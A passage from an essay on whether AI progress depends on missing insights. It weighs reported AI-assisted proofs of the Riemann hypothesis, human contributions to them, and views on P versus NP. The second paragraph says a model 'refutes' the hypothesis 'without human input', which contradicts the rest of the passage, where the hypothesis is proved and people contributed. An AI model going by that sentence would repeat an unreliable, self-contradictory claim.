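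The Riemann hypothesis is an even better comparison because Byrnes used it himself. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. In June 2025, Byrnes argued that a valuable idea in AI could stay hidden, just as the hypothesis had remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Seventeen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the day after the announcement.

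Byrnes's analogy still shows that good ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but it no longer suggests that language models can't find them. The results are also evidence against his claim that such models are naturally limited to existing human knowledge. A model that refutes a famous hypothesis without human input is hard to put in the same category as PyTorch, the programming library he compared them to.

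But people did contribute to the Riemann proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that Alpöge was useful earlier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a human proof emerged while mathematicians were still checking the AI one. Carl Franzen observes in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

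General-purpose models produced these proofs, which suggests that compute can lead to insight, but this too is an inference. None of the announcements compares models trained with different amounts of compute. The models also benefited from years of better algorithms and data, which is the mixture Yudkowsky warned about in 2021. The evidence is good that compute, algorithms and data together can produce new ideas, but it is much less clear how much compute contributed.

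### From proofs to AI design

Finding a better way to build AI is in some ways harder for today's models than proving a theorem. A computer can check a proof without running an experiment, so a model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. To check a new training method, researchers have to train a model with it, possibly at large scale. Mathematicians had also stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely, whereas nobody can say what the missing insight in AI is supposed to be. These differences may help explain why the models in Epoch AI's October test failed to invent a good post-training method, although they were weaker than the models that produced the proofs.

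One difference works in the other direction. No human has read the whole Riemann proof, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This bothers mathematicians because they want to understand the result. An AI company could use a better training method without knowing why it worked, as developers have done with much of deep learning.

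Fortnow thinks missing insights limit progress on the P versus NP problem in mathematics, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In the Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on it to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because too many intermediate discoveries are missing. A commenter replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The commenter added that people eventually proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler proposed it.

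Fortnow's confidence should carry somewhat less weight because a month earlier he had admitted that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. Others have become more careful about such forecasts. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure about such things any more, and he woke up the next morning to news of the proof.
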